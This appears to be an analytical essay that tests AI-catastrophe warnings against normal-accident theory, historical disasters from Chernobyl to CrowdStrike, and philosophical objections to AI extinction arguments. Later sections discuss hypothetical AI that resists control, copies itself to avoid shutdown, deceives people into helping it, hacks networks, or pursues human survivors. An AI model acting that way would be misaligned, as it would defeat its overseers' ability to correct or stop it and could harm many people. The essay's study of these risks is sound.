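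An agent that trades shares is riskier. Its orders move prices, other firms' programs react to the new prices, and those programs' orders change what the agent does next, all in a fraction of a second. Williams and Yampolskiy cite automated trading as a case where a system that seems normal can fail catastrophically before its operators realise anything is wrong. Like a chemical plant, the agent is part of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. An exchange can loosen the coupling by suspending trading when prices fall too fast.

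Suppose a company has a thousand agents writing its software. They read and change the same files, so one agent's mistake can become another's starting point. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this process in groups of AI agents generally. If the agents share an underlying model, they may also share its blind spots, so an agent reviewing another's code may miss the same error. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents so close and similar that bad patterns spread faster between them.

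*The CASE Framework* (2026) points out that testing each agent alone would not reveal these interactions. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had already questioned whether studying one person delegating to one AI system was enough, and set out research on many people and many systems.

The thousand agents are clearly a complex system, but how tightly coupled they are depends on how the company releases its software. If every change has to wait for a human reviewer, the system has some slack, like a research firm. If agents can send changes straight to customers, the system is closer to a chemical plant.

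*The CASE Framework* also uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how connections in a network determine how far something can spread. In a simple model, each agent that picks up an error passes it to *k* others on average. If *k* is below 1, the error dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *k*) agents, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the error may reach a large share of the thousand. The company could lower *k* by using a variety of models or by limiting what agents can write to shared memory. It could also divide the agents into isolated groups of twenty, so that no error reaches more than twenty agents.

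If the groups really are isolated, that limits escalation by limiting the number of agents affected. It doesn't limit the damage, because one agent with access to the payment system could do more harm than nineteen without it.

### From some accident to a catastrophe

The theory supports a prediction that some AI deployments will have accidents nobody foresaw, but not a prediction of when. If a system has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, an accident is certain in the long run, but the chance of an accident during a working life of forty years is only about 0.4 per cent. With a thousand such systems, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 98 per cent, assuming that they fail independently. Companies already use AI in many places, so it is plausible that one of these deployments will have a normal accident. It is much less clear that any particular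 one will, and Perrow's theory offers no support for a deadline like Hinton's.

The theory also does not predict how much damage an accident will do. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow's grid covers only how likely an accident is, and that the loss depends on what the system could release or destroy. A teddy bear factory would not explode even if it were as complex as an oil refinery.

The method Williams and Yampolskiy propose for rating AI systems has the same problem. It combines scores for coupling and complexity into a risk of accident, from "low" to "catastrophic". A robot vacuum cleaner is rated "medium", the same as tightly coupled linear systems such as dams. They do estimate damage separately, partly from how much energy the system uses or produces, which works well for dams but less well for software. For example, they class the control of life support by HAL 9000, the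 computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as low-energy, although it could kill the whole crew.

Their other measure is how much damage a malicious person could do with the system. This is at least the right kind of question, though they admit it is hard to answer. For an AI system that controls a nuclear plant's cooling, the worst result is a lost day of work if the backup cooling works, the loss of the reactor core if it does not, and harm to millions if the containment also fails. Even their estimate for the vacuum cleaner, a few hundred dollars of damage at most, was too low. A similar robot later became tangled in a sleeping person's hair, and paramedics had to remove it.

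Perrow's theory provides one good defence of people who warn of an AI accident without describing it. A normal accident arises from interactions that nobody foresaw, so it is unfair to demand a description of them in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* would add that accidents come from many contributing factors rather than a neat chain of events.

This excuses them from describing the exact sequence, but they still have to explain what the systems can reach and why the barriers might all fail together. An engineer can know that a refinery holds enough fuel to destroy the surrounding streets without knowing which valve will fail. Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for each step of a chain. That is hard to supply when nobody can foresee the interactions, but it should be enough to name the general types of interaction, such as agents sharing files or trading in the same market.

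### Are the ratings more than hindsight?

Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's grid does not match the accident record. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, but at the time of their paper, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial flying was very safe. Mining and oil refining, which he rated as less risky, have a much worse history. Leveson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to vague definitions and to giving a whole industry one rating when the designs within it differ.

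Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex or tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, his theory is partly circular. People can also interpret the same history in opposite ways. The alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons that Scott Sagan collected might show that the country was lucky or that its safeguards worked.

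The best reply to the charge of circularity is to rate systems before they fail. Perrow suggested testing his scheme with more rigorous concepts on systems he had not already included. Leveson and colleagues would rate the features of each system's design instead of rating its industry. Williams and Yampolskiy rate AI systems in advance, but only in coarse categories, because they think finer ones would be arbitrary. They accept that complexity is partly subjective, since a process that baffles a new operator may seem simple to an experienced one.

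AI is a good subject for such a test because Perrow's original chart did not include it. Researchers could rate several hundred deployments now, publish the ratings and compare them with the accidents of the next few years. Until someone does this, a high rating is a reason to examine a system carefully, but only weak evidence that it will fail. The blog post *Normal incidents* (2023) reports that other theories have largely replaced Perrow's in safety science, but describes the idea of a normal accident as still useful.

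### Why Chernobyl does not count

Popular accounts often treat the major disasters of the 1980s as proof that Perrow was right. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that Chernobyl, Challenger and the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal confirmed his warnings "perfectly". An encyclopedia entry, also called *Normal Accidents*, cites Challenger as confirmation.

Perrow disagreed, judging that Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl were failures of management rather than normal accidents. Better management could have prevented them, whereas a normal accident can happen to an organisation doing everything right.

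Perrow did not consider Chernobyl the kind of accident that is bound to happen. This undermines a common argument that an "AI Chernobyl" is bound to happen because AI is complex and tightly coupled. His judgement also leaves the theory with less evidence about very large losses. Three Mile Island, the accident that inspired it, wrecked a reactor and came close to a disastrous release of radiation, but Bhopal and Chernobyl, which killed large numbers of people, are among the disasters he excluded.

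The distinction is not sharp, however. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents*, a test of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown, which sounds much like Perrow's warning about precautions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) finds bad organisational habits at Three Mile Island too. Operators there had become used to dealing with small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them.

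Barkett and colleagues take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. The phrase describes how people gradually come to accept a dangerous practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are coming to accept danger in the same way. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release without a disaster seems to justify the next. Warnings may not reach the people who decide, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

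This account is a better basis for comparing AI with Chernobyl or Challenger than Perrow's theory is, because it explains how competent people could let several barriers weaken at once. It also implies that they could stop this weakening, for example by giving safety staff the authority to delay a release. But it does not explain how an AI failure would spread or how much it would destroy. Barkett and colleagues say their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They chose accidents with unusually thorough investigations, and organisations that have drifted without an accident seldom open their records.

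## Past disasters as comparisons

Barkett and colleagues compared AI companies with organisations whose failures investigators had examined in detail. Public speakers who mention Chernobyl or the Hindenburg rarely go into such detail, but how well a past disaster serves as a guide to AI depends on how it began, which barriers failed, how it grew and why it stopped.

The table lists answers to these questions for two nuclear accidents, an airship fire and three software failures, none of which involved modern AI.

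| Disaster | Initiating event | Failed barrier | Escalation | What ended it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Pumps that supplied cooling water stopped | A relief valve stuck open, while a light suggested it had closed | Operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted | Operators closed a backup valve and restored cooling | One reactor, about $1 billion in clean-up costs, no detectable deaths |
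| Chernobyl, 1986 | Operators ran a test at dangerously low power | They had disabled safety systems, and the emergency shutdown briefly raised the power | Explosions opened the reactor, and a fire spread fallout across Europe | The fire died down after about ten days, and workers enclosed the ruin | About 30 deaths within months, thousands more projected, some 350,000 people moved |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | Leaking hydrogen caught fire, probably from a static spark | The airship lacked non-flammable helium, which the United States would not export | Flames consumed the ship in about half a minute | The gas burned up | 36 deaths, one airship |
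| Flash crash, May 2010 | A program began selling $4.1 billion of share-index futures | The program had no price limit, and market-wide halts did not trigger | Other programs traded faster or withdrew, and prices collapsed | An automatic five-second pause in futures trading | A fall of about 9 per cent, mostly reversed within the hour |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A technician left new code off one of eight servers | Nobody checked the installation, and staff overlooked 97 automatic emails | Old code sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes | Staff stopped the system | Over $460 million, and soon the firm's independence |
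| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The company sent out a faulty update | A checking program passed it, and every customer received it at once | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and staff repaired machines by hand | About $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |

### How the damage grew

Operators at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl misunderstood the state of a reactor and made it worse, but Chernobyl did far more harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people around Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives. A strong containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no such building. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, estimated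 that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates that include the rest of Europe are higher.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) uses Chernobyl to argue that developers should make good values part of a model's training instead of adding safeguards afterwards. Engineers had added safety devices to an inherently unsafe reactor, the devices failed in exceptional circumstances, and the industry learned to design safer reactors. The reactor's design was at fault. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 report explains that inserting the control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, could at first increase it. But at Three Mile Island, a thick building around the reactor served as an external safeguard and protected the public after the reactor had failed. Together, the two accidents are a better argument for combining safe design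 with added safeguards than for replacing one with the other.

In the flash crash, programs that each followed a simple rule made one another's behaviour worse. The selling program was set to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought its contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume of trading, so the program sold even faster. The two US market regulators found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, although they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The crash may also have been partly due to misuse. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, and the American authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash.

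At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, staff made the problem worse by trying to repair it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, so those servers began to run the old code too. CrowdStrike's security software has deep access to the operating system, so when a faulty update made it fail, the whole computer failed. Staff found the fault quickly, but computers that could not start could not download the correction. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of Windows computers were affected, but many of these belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

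### Two meanings of a "Chernobyl moment"

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, told The Guardian in February 2026 that the Hindenburg fire had destroyed worldwide interest in airships and that AI could suffer something similar, Futurism reported. He thought that companies desperate for customers were releasing tools before they understood the flaws. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* objects that he predicts a single future event when the harm is already constant. This is a fair complaint about what people pay attention to, but it does not refute Wooldridge's prediction, because road crashes kill more than a million people a year without destroying confidence in cars, while 36 deaths in front of newsreel cameras helped end passenger airship travel.

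According to Futurism, The Economist reported in March 2026 that AI executives feared a Chernobyl-style event. UNIAN's Ukrainian report *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* explains that they fear both the destruction itself and the damage to the technology's reputation. The scenario they discuss most often is a large cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet, or even electricity and water.

In WIRED in mid-2026, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper and other American and Chinese researchers raised the prospect of a "Chernobyl moment". Flash.gr's *Σήμα κινδύνου από κορυφαίους ερευνητές για καταστροφές επιπέδου Τσέρνομπιλ*, a Greek account of such a warning, describes a single incident that does great harm and abruptly halts development. It also suggests part of a mechanism. People increasingly rely on AI-written code they do not understand, which passes basic tests but may fail in rare conditions.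 AI systems also now help run factories, vehicles and energy networks, where one wrong decision can set off others.

The phrase therefore has two meanings, a large physical or economic harm and a loss of public trust that halts a technology. One can happen without the other. Three Mile Island caused no detectable deaths but still became a symbol of nuclear danger. The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, yet pesticide production continued worldwide. Automated trading continued after the flash crash and the Knight Capital trading loss, and CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers after its outage.

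Some speakers see a possible benefit in such a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of an AI company privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Hinton had suggested in November 2025 that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to understand the danger, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025).

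Past disasters offer some support for this hope. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted one international convention on reporting nuclear accidents promptly and another on helping the countries affected. American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares within weeks of the flash crash. But these measures dealt with failures that investigators could describe. If the cause of a disaster remained in dispute, governments might adopt strict rules that addressed the wrong problem.

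### What happened to nuclear power

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, claims that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. The history of reactor construction supports only part of the claim about nuclear power.

In the United States, the decline began before either accident. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, they ordered none. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while reactors took longer to build and cost more. They still completed many reactors already under construction, so the number in operation rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. New safety rules after Three Mile Island made a recovery harder by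 adding to delays and costs. Regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012.

Builders started work on 44 reactors worldwide in 1976 and never matched that number again in the twentieth century. The number in operation still grew from 363 in 1985 to 416 in 1990, mostly because builders finished reactors they had begun before Chernobyl. They started far fewer in the following decade. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, but France increased nuclear power's share of its electricity from about a quarter in 1980 to about three-quarters in 1990.

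So the accidents probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had economic causes, and countries responded to them very differently. Passenger airships disappeared after the Hindenburg disaster, but they too were already in decline. Britain had abandoned them after the R101 crash killed 48 people in 1930, and by 1939 Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane.

Airlines and utilities had alternatives to the technologies they gave up. A company that uses AI to write software may have nothing comparable except going back to slower work, and its competitors in other countries might not do the same. An accident could still ruin the company responsible or lead one government to restrict AI severely, but it is much less likely to end the use of AI everywhere.

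AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, while AI executives advertise the danger of their products. It is hard to say how this would affect public trust after a disaster. People who had heard the warnings might be less shocked, or they might find it harder to forgive companies that had continued anyway.

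### Aircraft, revolvers and foggy roads

Everyday comparisons instead concern how much risk a reasonable person would accept. The Russian news outlet Holod reports one from Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, co-founders of the American news site Axios. They wrote that AI's creators put the chance that it will destroy humanity at one in ten or perhaps one in five, and asked whether anyone would board a plane with those odds.

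Nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of killing everyone aboard. Arnold Barnett and a colleague at MIT estimated that between 2018 and 2022 commercial flying killed one passenger for every 13.7 million boardings, so such a plane would be more than a million times as dangerous as an ordinary flight. But the figure for AI comes from people's judgement, not from a long record like the one for flying. The comparison shows how alarming the AI figure would be if it were right, but it isn't evidence that the figure is right. It also doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, though listeners who can picture a plane crash may not notice that the explanation is missing.

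Russell accused governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of death is about 17 per cent, which happens to fall between the odds VandeHei and Allen gave. Anyone can calculate the revolver's odds because its mechanism is simple and fully known. With AI, people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether one is possible at all. The comparison works better as a complaint that nobody asked the rest of the world to consent to the risk.

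Missing brakes alone do not make a car cause a disaster. The car rolls to a stop in an empty, level car park, but it may kill someone on a steep road above a village. Anyone who compares AI to a car without brakes has to say what corresponds to the steep road and the village.

Angus's *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence* repeats a richer comparison from a Chinese researcher, who in WIRED likened AI development to driving ever faster as the road narrows and the fog thickens. For a car, the relation between speed and danger can be calculated, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 83 metres from 100. A driver who can see 60 metres ahead can therefore stop in time at 50 kilometres an hour but not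 at 100.

For AI, the stopping distance would be the time developers need to build safeguards once they recognise a danger, and the visibility would be how far ahead they can recognise it. Researchers could try to measure both. The comparison gives a good reason to slow down without knowing exactly what is on the road, as drivers often do. But it assumes there is something on the road to hit, and it can't be used to estimate how bad the collision would be.

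### How to test an argument from analogy

A comparison can be useful without a shared mechanism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and finds that many of these lessons do not depend on a close similarity. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is a useful warning to anyone designing an AI treaty, even though software is very different from uranium. Differences can also be informative. Software is much harder for international inspectors to monitor than nuclear material, so some scholars suggest monitoring computer chips instead.

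*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by misaligned AI, and concedes that the sources and likelihood of the AI risk can seem unclear by comparison. This weakness is tolerable in a proposal about who should pay, because a reactor's owner and an AI system's developer might both cause more damage than they could afford, however the damage came about.

Using a past disaster to predict an AI disaster requires a similar cause, because that is what makes a similar result likely. Hatz notes that historians have only one nuclear history to learn from and cannot rerun it with different choices. A sensible test is to list the causal features that the past disaster and the AI case share and those that differ, then work out whether each difference makes the predicted loss more or less likely.

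Suppose someone predicts an "AI CrowdStrike", in which a faulty update to a popular AI agent stops work at thousands of companies. As with CrowdStrike, one supplier would serve many customers with identical copies that update automatically and have deep access to customers' computers. But CrowdStrike's software stopped the machines it damaged, while a faulty agent might keep working and delete files or send payments, as Knight's old code kept sending orders. The loss could therefore be larger. The analogy is fairly strong, and it supports a prediction of several days' disruption and a loss of billions of dollars.

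The comparison with Chernobyl is weaker. AI companies may share the plant's production pressure and its casual treatment of safeguards, as Barkett and colleagues would expect. But an AI system has no equivalent of a reactor's core, so a large loss is less likely unless the system has access to something dangerous, such as a power grid or a laboratory. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, but a prediction of catastrophe has to establish those consequences.

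Four other differences between AI and the older technologies are harder to assess, because each can make a disaster either worse or easier to stop.

Building a second reactor takes years, whereas copying a model takes little more than storage and a fast connection. The same fault can therefore appear in many places at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* adds that models spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights, the numbers that training produces. Corrections are just as easy to copy, however. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

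Knight lost its money in 45 minutes, and much of the flash crash took less than five. Faster systems leave people less time to intervene, so speed raises the risk of disaster mainly where the barriers depend on people. Automatic barriers may still act in time. An automatic pause stopped the fall in the futures market, and no human trader could have ordered it quickly enough.

The biggest gap in the historical comparisons is that none of the six disasters involved a machine that resisted the people trying to bring it under control. They therefore cannot show whether an AI agent would resist, or how well. A capable agent might look for a way around whatever stops it, so barriers that would each stop a passive hazard, such as melted reactor fuel, could all fail for the same reason.

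After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities could evacuate the area around the reactor. Software that runs in many countries has no equivalent area. The lack of a fixed site is a serious problem for small models, or for an agent that has copied itself to many computers. It is less serious for a large model that only a few data centres can run, because those data centres use a lot of electricity and are easy to find.

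### Why each loss had a limit

People can explain why each of these disasters ended. The Hindenburg ran out of hydrogen, and the fire at Chernobyl could release only what was in one reactor. Wind carried the fallout a long way but also diluted it. Knight Capital could lose no more than it and its creditors had. In the flash crash, buyers returned once shares were cheap enough. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached only Windows computers that ran the company's software and were online during the 78 minutes before the company withdrew the file, and it couldn't spread from one computer to another.

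Many people outside each disaster could also help. The Soviet Union sent hundreds of thousands of workers to clean up after Chernobyl, and the plant's other three reactors went back into service, the last running until 2000. Rival investors rescued Knight with $400 million. Computers without CrowdStrike's software worked normally, so engineers could use them to find and distribute the fix.

Humanity has survived every past disaster, but this is weak evidence that a worse one is impossible, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction. The reasons people survived are more useful, since we can ask whether each would still apply to an accident involving AI.

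*AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) claims that the effects of past disasters were always local, like those of the 1917 explosion that destroyed much of Halifax, Canada, and that even a nuclear war would spare a few villages. It argues that losing control of AI would be worse because AI will be far more intelligent than any human. Intelligence is a relevant difference, but the paper does not explain how it would lead to the death of everyone in those villages.

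Its history is also wrong, because diseases have spread across the world many times. One such outbreak, in 1977, may have been an accident. The influenza virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It copied itself, had no fixed site and reached most of the world, which are three of the features that make people doubt whether an AI accident would stay small. The outbreak was fairly mild, though, partly because many older people were already immune.

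An argument that AI would cause human extinction has to explain why no such limit would apply. The hazard would have to kill even people on remote islands and survivors who have adapted to it, without running out or weakening with distance as fallout does. Repeated accidents of the familiar kind would not cause extinction. Based on the Chernobyl Forum's estimate of deaths, it would take about two million Chernobyls to kill everyone alive today, and people would presumably stop building reactors long before that many accidents had happened.

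Hinton's argument about extinction depends on an AI having goals, which his Chernobyl comparison leaves out. According to Dir.bg, he told Channel 4 News that a superintelligent AI might see people as an obstacle to its goals. If it did, it would have a reason to continue after the first disaster and pursue the survivors. Reactors and faulty updates have no goals, which is one reason the harm from past accidents was limited. That limit would not apply to an AI that had such goals and could act on them.

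## The objection that no mechanism is given, and the replies

An AI that pursued its own goals might escape the limits that ended past disasters, but critics ask how. Some doubt that any series of steps leads from today's systems to human extinction. Others think the argument for the risk fails before it reaches any particular steps. Many replies assume an AI that resists control, so they offer less support for a warning about accidents.

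### What would have to happen

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* what "would actually have to happen" for extinction by a rogue superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, to become a realistic threat. Seven weeks earlier, leading researchers had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

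Richards and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the history of life, where one species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. That would change only if machines could run everything from the mines to the chip factories, which would take a long time to achieve and give people many chances to stop. AI can't hunt anyone unless it controls weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

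Richards and colleagues make a reasonable case against extinction in the near future, but past extinctions may not include everything a new kind of machine could do. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and may have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that a less intelligent species can destroy more intelligent ones. It also counts against their case, because it shows that mass extinction does not require an enemy, although the plants needed a very long time.

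They accept that an AI accident could kill millions of people, for example if a government built AI into an automatic system for launching nuclear weapons. They think a flawed AI is more likely to cause such an accident than a superintelligent one. They object to the further step from such a disaster to the end of humanity, so their objection does not apply to a forecast like Hinton's blackout.

### From risks people can study to risks they cannot

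David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to how people respond to research on the better-understood dangers. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all turn out to be unlikely to kill everyone, so people who believe the total risk is high attribute it to things with much less evidence behind them, such as engineered pandemics and future AI. Thorstad calls this "regression to the inscrutable". In the 2025 podcast interview *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert quote his complaint that people "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks".

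Suppose someone lists ten possible causes of human extinction this century and gives each a 1 per cent chance, for a total of about 10 per cent. She then rules out eight of them. The remaining two now account for all of the risk, but the total has fallen to about 2 per cent. She could keep it at 10 per cent only by raising each of the two to about 5 per cent, and nothing she has learned justifies that.

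Pierson suggested that it might be reasonable to worry most about dangers that nobody can rule out. Thorstad agreed that any large risk must come from those dangers, but he saw no good evidence that the risk is large. Gibert compared the problem to checking a book for mistakes. Thorstad explained that an author who knows one of 50 sentences is false, and has confirmed the other 49, should conclude that the last one is false, but if the author doesn't know of any mistake, the 49 correct sentences are a reason to trust the 50th.

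Thorstad would also lower his estimate of the risk from AI as the more familiar dangers prove survivable. This seems only partly right. The rarity of asteroid strikes has no bearing on the risk from AI. But research on pandemics and nuclear war suggests that people are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, scattered and adaptable, and this would also protect them in many AI disasters. Thorstad could name only one mammal that a pandemic has driven to extinction, a species of rat on a single island. This is weaker evidence that people would survive an AI that deliberately pursues survivors.

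AI is also easier to understand than it used to be, because researchers can now run experiments on systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

### Gaps in the standard argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the usual case for AI as an extinction risk is unsound because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is that AI will become so much more intelligent than people that they lose control of it. This requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about almost anything. The second premise is that an AI with any level of intelligence could have any goal, however pointless. This is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given end. But a system with general intelligence could presumably also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

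One reply is that a system could reflect on ethics without caring about it. A skilled fraudster understands why his victims would object and cheats them anyway. If an AI could understand everything relevant to gaining power in the same way, the argument would need only one sense of "intelligence". This seems persuasive, but it shows only that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, and anyone who predicts extinction still has to explain why it would have them.

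In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace divides the argument into three steps: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be very bad for people, and the systems will be powerful enough to achieve them. She finds gaps in all three.

A system can work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. An AI that helps to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good manager without trying to take over the world to increase sales. Its values might also be close enough to human ones to avoid catastrophe. AI systems that generate pictures of faces rarely leave out the nose, and AI systems may learn equally well what people care about. Grace argues that individual intelligence contributes less to power than people assume. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can buy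 drinks from overseas. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

Grace thinks it may be possible to fill some of these gaps. She also describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which makes her objections easier to test. In one of her scenarios, companies mostly want AI systems that turn an input into an output, such as a description into a picture, without trying to bring anything about. Companies have since built agents, so there is also demand for other kinds of systems, but this doesn't establish that the agents pursue goals consistently enough to be dangerous.

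To fill Grace's gaps, someone would have to show how AI systems acquire goals and what gives them power. This doesn't require predicting every step, and researchers could realistically obtain the information.

### Losing to a better chess player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, often answers the demand for a mechanism with a comparison to chess, as do others. A beginner who plays the strongest chess program cannot predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. But he can be very confident that he will lose. In the same way, people might reasonably expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how.

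The comparison shows that it can be rational to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But the beginner's prediction is safe because he knows that the program selects moves that lead to checkmate, that it has beaten much stronger players, and that both sides start with the same pieces.

Most accidents have no such opponent. The agent that overloaded a worn power line was not trying to cause a blackout, and a worse blackout would not have served its goals. Its skill at managing electricity does not imply that its mistakes will get past every barrier. If anything, a more skilful agent should make fewer mistakes. The chess reply therefore applies only to misaligned AI whose goals conflict with human survival, and does not support a warning about mistakes.

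Even a determined opponent can outperform humans only at tasks where it is possible to do better than they do. At noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player can only draw with a careful child. Grace points out that nobody knows how much better than humans it is possible to be at the tasks that matter for gaining power. She suspects the answer is a lot, but chaotic systems such as the weather may remain unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is.

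Resources also matter, not only intelligence. The best chess program cannot win with a lone king against a king and queen, and elephants do not rule gnats, although they are much cleverer. An AI might start without money, legal rights or anyone's trust, and Grace sees no reason to assume that intelligence always outweighs such disadvantages.

Someone who uses the chess reply therefore has to argue that an AI would have a goal incompatible with human survival, that greater intelligence would help it enough, and that it would start with enough resources. If all of that is true, it would be unreasonable to also demand the exact moves.

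### Chances to intervene

Another objection is that people could choose not to build a dangerous system, or could turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful and malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off. He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use.

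*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines such remarks with those of Richards and colleagues into a single argument that people are able to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Before it could do so, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. They could intervene at each of these checkpoints.

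Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money in financial markets, trick people into helping it, hack into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

This reply is partly an argument from definition. Calling a system superintelligent does not show that a given military network has a weakness it could exploit, or that a copy could run on whatever computers it reached. Each is a separate claim that someone could investigate. The reply also does little to defend a warning about ordinary accidents. A faulty program does not secretly copy itself to avoid being switched off, so Schmidt's question is a good one if an AI has only made a mistake. The difficulty then is whether anyone can act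 quickly enough, and whether society can manage without the system.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree to stop. AI models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and methods for explaining how models work can give misleading results. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company joined it.

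The conclusion of the checkpoints argument is that people can prevent the disaster, which is a weaker claim than that they probably will. For example, a town may have twenty years to repair its flood defences and still flood because it never repaired them.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this kind of disaster from another route to extinction, "accidents and misuse". But their examples of that route, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, are all misuse, so even this careful philosophical paper doesn't describe how an accident would kill everyone.

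### Many unlikely routes

Another reply is that catastrophe might happen in many ways, so the total risk could be substantial even if each way is unlikely. Refuting one scenario would then do little to refute the overall risk. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen similarly complains that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control. He sees the basic danger as the power AI would confer and how much easier dangerous technologies would become to build.

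If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 9.6 per cent. The combined risk is therefore large even though a sceptic could call each route improbable.

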